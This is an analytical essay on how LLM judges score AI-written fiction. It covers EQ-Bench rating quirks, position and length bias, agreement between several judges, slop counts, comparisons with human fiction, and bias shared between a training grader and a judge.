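EQ-Bench ratings don't reliably predict how often one model beats another. In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) trained a small Qwen model to write stories and ran the benchmark with GPT-5.2 as the judge. The trained model's rating was 577 points above the original's, so it should have won about 97% of their comparisons, but it won 69.3%. One variant of the method led the original by 395 points but lost slightly more than half of their comparisons. The two measures can differ because ratings also depend on margins and on matches against other models, but a lead of several hundred points is clearly weaker evidence than it would be in chess.

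A model's rating can also change without the model writing anything new, because it depends on which other models are in the pool. Epoch AI's *Lech Mazur Writing* cites this as its reason for keeping only the older 0–10 scores from Lech Mazur's story benchmark. EQ-Bench limits the problem by fixing DeepSeek-R1 at 1500 and the small model ministral-3b at 200. However, Sui and colleagues found that after EQ-Bench changed its judge from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Sonnet 4, most of the leaderboard's pairwise ratings still came from the old judge.

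### Criteria against ornament

Three of the nine criteria in the pairwise comparison target clichés, "flowery verbosity & show-offy vocab maxxing", and excessive metaphor. These help only if the other six don't reward the same ornament.

Motwani and colleagues decide each comparison by adding up the plus signs a judge gives each story, so an ornate story can win even if the judge marks it down for ornament. Suppose the judge mistakes the ornate story's odd images for originality. The judge might give it three plus signs each for originality, writing quality and atmosphere, and two for character. The plain story might get three each for avoiding verbosity and metaphor, and one each for coherence, following instructions and avoiding clichés. The ornate story would then win by 11 to 9.

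Mazur's benchmark limits how much a high score on one criterion can offset a low score on another. It takes the square root of each criterion's score, averages the roots with set weights, and squares the result. With equal weights, a story with scores of 9 and 1 gets 4, while one with two 5s gets 5. *HoWToBench*, by Feng, Wang and colleagues, arranges the judge's criteria in a tree because judges often combine many qualities inconsistently. Neither method helps if the judge gives ornate prose high scores on every criterion.

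Paech also acknowledges biases that EQ-Bench doesn't correct. According to the Japanese guide, the judge may favor its own writing, penalize erotica too severely, lean toward a cheerful or a dark tone, or prefer the phrases that language models overuse. That last bias would be especially damaging here, since the benchmark would then reward tics. Wombatech's *Exploring the Art of AI* reprints Paech's more general warning that the judge's biases may "differ from your preferences".

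### What longer stories reveal

In EQ-Bench's long-form companion, a model writes about 30,000 tokens over several turns, which gives the judge far more chances to notice repetition. Suppose a model writes "voice barely above a whisper" once every 2,500 words on average. A 700-word excerpt would contain the phrase at least twice only about 3% of the time. A 30,000-token story, at roughly 22,500 words, would contain it about nine times.

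In Paech and colleagues' tests of tic suppression, DPO lowered gemma-3-12b's scores much more on long stories than on ordinary pieces, which fits this reasoning. But long stories also test whether a writer can keep a plot consistent, so plot problems could explain some of the larger drop.

Even a long story usually has only one heroine and one ending, so the judge still can't detect names or plots that recur across stories.

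### Showing pairs in both orders

EQ-Bench's judge compares each pair of stories twice, once in each order, and the program averages the results. If a judge picked the first story 80% of the time regardless of content, each story would get 80% in one order and 20% in the other, for an average of 50%. Averaging removes a simple preference for one position, but it requires twice as many comparisons. It has no effect on a preference for ornate prose, which is the same in both orders.

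Asking a judge the same question several times has a similar limit. In FictionBench, another benchmark that Motwani and colleagues used, GPT-5.2 judges each of 40 pairs seven times. The trained model won 73.9% of the 280 verdicts. The margin of error would be about 5 percentage points if all the verdicts were independent, but about 14 points if the seven verdicts on each pair always agreed, because there would then be only 40 independent results.

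### Controlling for length and style

Judges often prefer longer texts, so EQ-Bench cuts both stories to 4,000 characters, or about 700 words, before comparing them. But Sui and colleagues found that the median story by the ten leading models had 1,102 words. In a story of that length, the cut removes the last third, including any tidy resolution or solemn last line. The rubric scores have a different weakness, which is that shorter stories tend to score lower.

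Mazur's benchmark instead requires stories of 600 to 800 words, so the judge can read the whole story and padding gains little. Each story must also include ten assigned elements, such as a character, an object and a setting. This makes the comparisons fairer, but it means the benchmark can't show which elements a model would choose by default, such as a lighthouse.

Other benchmarks let the length vary and correct for it afterwards. The method comes from the length-controlled version of AlpacaEval, a test of chat answers, which Dubois and colleagues introduced in 2024. They fitted a logistic regression to the judge's choices, with terms for the two models, the difference in length and the difficulty of the instruction. They then calculated how often each model would win if the answers were equally long. This raised the benchmark's rank correlation with public votes on the website Chatbot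 Arena from 0.94 to 0.98. A simplified version for two models is

$$\log \frac{P}{1-P} = \theta + \varphi\, d$$

where *P* is the probability that model A beats model B, *d* measures how much longer A's text is, *φ* is the judge's reward for length, and *θ* is A's advantage at equal length.

Here is an example with invented numbers. Let *d* be 1 when A's story is twice as long as B's, and suppose that comparisons among many models give a *φ* of 0.6. A's stories are always twice as long as B's and win 62% of the time. The left side of the formula is then log(0.62/0.38), or 0.49, and subtracting 0.6 leaves a *θ* of −0.11. At equal length, A would therefore have won 47% of the time.

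The same approach works for any feature a program can measure. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes a chatbot ranking that controls for formatting and loading time as well as length.

Regression doesn't show why a feature is associated with winning, though. If some stories are longer because they have a subplot that readers enjoy, the correction removes credit the model earned. The correction also works only if its features measure the fault. EQ-Bench reports the share of words with three or more syllables as a measure of complex vocabulary, which could be included in the regression. But "The jar of Sam's laughter" contains no such words, so a correction based on that measure wouldn't penalise it.

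### Using several judges

Using several judges shows how much a result depends on any one of them. Motwani and colleagues had three models judge the original and trained versions of their Qwen model on EQ-Bench.

| Judge | Rubric score, original | Rubric score, trained | Comparisons won by trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 45.4 | 50.1 | 69.3% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 40.8 | 40.0 | 59.2% |
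| DeepSeek V3.2 | 51.2 | 58.1 | 65.4% |

All three judges preferred the trained model's stories in direct comparisons, but Claude gave them slightly lower rubric scores. The rating gains were 577, 105 and 524 points, but each judge has its own scale, so the win rates are a better basis for comparison. A study using only GPT-5.2 would have reported a larger improvement than one using only Claude.

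Choosing a judge from another model family also reduces the risk that it favors its own writing. EQ-Bench's *Emotional Intelligence Benchmark for LLMs* describes an older test of judges, in which each candidate judge scored texts by 19 models on 36 narrow criteria. The results include measures of each judge's bias toward its own writing and its family's. They also show how closely each judge's scores follow public votes on chatbots, a measure that would favor a judge with the public's taste over one with a professional writer's.

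Adding judges helps less when they share biases. Cao and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.61 between the weights different judges gave to various qualities. If the judges' errors were equally correlated, the average error of seven judges would still be 82% as large as that of one, and no number of judges could bring it below 78%. This is a rough estimate, because some of the shared weights must reflect sensible preferences.

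### Reporting tic counts beside quality

EQ-Bench's leaderboard has a "slop" column, which measures how often a model uses words and phrases that language models overuse, and another column for repetition. A program calculates both figures, so frequent tics would show up even if the judge rewarded them. NC-Bench also tests for overused words separately, in its *AI-ism word frequency* test. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 70.1% on it and Sonnet 4.5 only 54.8%, so models from the same company can differ considerably.

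*SlopBench* (2026) ranks 18 models entirely by surface habits, in four domains that include email and workplace chat. Its score describes how a model writes and doesn't estimate whether a text is bad or machine-written. The typical model now uses "delve", "tapestry" and "hope this email finds you" no more often than people do, so these terms add nothing to that model's score and dilute the measure. The ranking is also uncertain, and one model's plausible positions span ten places.

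Developers can lower a model's count of overused words and phrases without making its prose more varied, since a model trained to avoid the name "Elara" can still overuse "Tiber". Counting also misses much of what people mean by slop. Shaib and colleagues found that people's judgments of whether a text was slop were partly subjective but correlated with qualities such as coherence and relevance, which a phrase counter can't measure.

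A high quality rating with a high slop score is therefore ambiguous. The model may write good stories despite its tics, or the judge may rate stories higher because of them. Adding tics to a set of stories and comparing the ratings with those of the originals would separate the two explanations.

### Testing the judge first

Before relying on a judge, a developer can check that it rates a real story above the same words in random order, as Nik Khah and Bahreini did. This check takes little effort, but a judge could pass it and still rate grammatical nonsense highly.

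Sui and colleagues set a harder test, using short stories from *The New Yorker* and two collections of amateur fiction, *Tell Me a Story* and StoryStar. Sonnet 4 scored these and stories by the ten leading models with EQ-Bench's rubric. To limit length bias, they used only human stories of 2,000 to 3,000 words in this part of the test.

The researchers also used a method they call 100-Endings to measure how predictable the endings were. A Qwen model reads a story up to a given sentence and writes 100 possible endings. A second model counts how many don't match what actually happens, and the two models repeat this throughout the story. A high share of mismatches means the ending is hard to guess.

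| Stories | Rubric score | Failed guesses, whole story | Failed guesses, last fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten leading models | 81.9 | 63.0% | 21.5% |
| *The New Yorker* | 78.6 | 76.5% | 60.7% |
| *Tell Me a Story* | 60.9 | 69.3% | 31.1% |
| StoryStar | 45.8 | 65.6% | 37.5% |

The judge easily separated professional from amateur fiction but scored the models 3.3 points above the professionals, which is within the margin of error. Stories by GPT-5.2 in the same length range scored 84.3, a lead less likely to be due to chance. The *New Yorker* stories weren't written to the benchmark's prompts, so a rubric that includes following instructions may be a poor fit for them. Still, because the judge didn't rank professional fiction above a chatbot's first drafts, its scores aren't a safe guide to further improvement.

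Ranking by predictability reverses the order of the models and *The New Yorker*, but predictability isn't a measure of quality either. The StoryStar endings were harder to guess near the end than those from *Tell Me a Story*, which had much higher rubric scores, and a random ending would be hardest to guess. Five expert readers rated the tension in six model-written stories, and their ratings correlated with the measure at 0.66. With so few stories, chance would produce a correlation that strong about one time in six. The method is more convincing as a test for stock plots, because one model can guess another's ending when both have the same habits.

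### Human readers as a reference

Motwani and colleagues also asked three annotators with creative-writing experience to compare 500 pairs of stories without knowing which model wrote each. The annotators preferred the trained model's stories 70.5% of the time, almost exactly as often as GPT-5.2 did on EQ-Bench.

People and judges can produce similar totals while choosing different stories. Two judges who each favored one model 70% of the time, but chose independently, would disagree on 42% of the pairs. Agreement on individual pairs is therefore more informative. All three annotators agreed on 70.8% of pairs, so any two agreed on about 81% on average. We could hardly expect a judge to match a single annotator more often than that. For comparison, the reward models that Fein and colleagues trained matched Reddit votes on 78% of pairs, though with different stories and readers.

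Surge AI, a company that sells human ratings of AI output, uses expert writers instead of a language model as judges in its Hemingway-bench. The writers made more than 5,000 blind comparisons and also rated qualities such as verbosity, humor and coherence. Models from Google and Anthropic took the top three places. Surge argues that EQ-Bench rewards overwritten prose. The company has a commercial interest in that claim, but the results for *The New Yorker* make it plausible.

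Another advantage of human readers is that they remember earlier stories. Someone who compares hundreds of pairs may get tired of characters named Elara. Benchmarks that give each reader only a few pairs lose this advantage.

### Tastes that judges and training graders share

A bias is hardest to detect when the benchmark's judge shares it with the grader used in training. Suppose training improves a model's plots by 1 point and adds 3 units of ornament. If the grader and the judge both add half a point per unit of ornament, both will score the stories 2.5 points higher than before. Readers who subtract half a point per unit will score them half a point lower.

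The other defences would not reveal the error in this invented case. Reversing the order of the stories changes nothing, and a length correction has no effect if the stories are equally long. A slop score stays low if the imagery is new. A second judge with the same preferences also gives a gain of 2.5 points, which makes the result look more reliable than it is.

A different judge model may still reward the same qualities as the grader used in training. Motwani and colleagues trained their model with a frozen copy of itself as the grader, then used judges from three other companies. But the training criteria rewarded vivid imagery, sensory detail and original ideas, and the benchmark similarly rewards atmosphere and originality. The judges' approval could therefore partly reflect this overlap. The annotators' preference for the trained model is better evidence of a real improvement because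 it doesn't depend on a language model's output.

Human votes can't settle every case, since general readers may share some of the judges' preferences while expert writers reject them. A stronger test would have the training grader, an unrelated judge, general readers and expert writers compare the same stories from before and after training. Each reader would also need to see enough stories to notice what the model repeats.
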